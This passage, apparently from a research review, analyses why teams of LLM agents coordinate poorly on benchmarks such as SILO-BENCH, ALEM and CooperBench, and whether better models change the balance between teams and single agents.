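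*Agents combine information badly.* In 86 SILO-BENCH runs, agents had complete data but gave wrong answers. Gemini's coordination score in ALEM fell from 17.5 to 9.7 when it reasoned less, which also supports this. But the weakness is not specific to teams, because a single agent with all the data also failed more often as the data grew.

Poor division of work best explains why the same models, under the same budget, gained 81% on financial analysis but lost at least 39% on Minecraft planning. It also explains why the 16 agents all fixed the same fault. It does not explain the errors in the maze, where the division was simple and agents still misread each other's coordinates.

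The models tested were old. The maze study used models from 2025 or earlier, CooperBench used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the strongest models in ALEM, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, have since had successors. Better models generally coordinate better. In the maze study, larger models and those that reason before answering usually did better in pairs, with some exceptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score in ALEM was about twice that of any other model. But GPT-5.4 shows that a model can improve in general skill without coordinating better, so the scores of older models are a poor guide to how newer ones would do.

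As models improve, a single agent can hold more data and complete more steps, so dividing the work helps less. Teams could therefore coordinate better and still fall further behind a single agent on jobs that one agent can handle. Teams would then have the advantage on jobs that are too long for one agent, need to finish sooner than one agent could manage, or involve information that different people are unwilling to pool.
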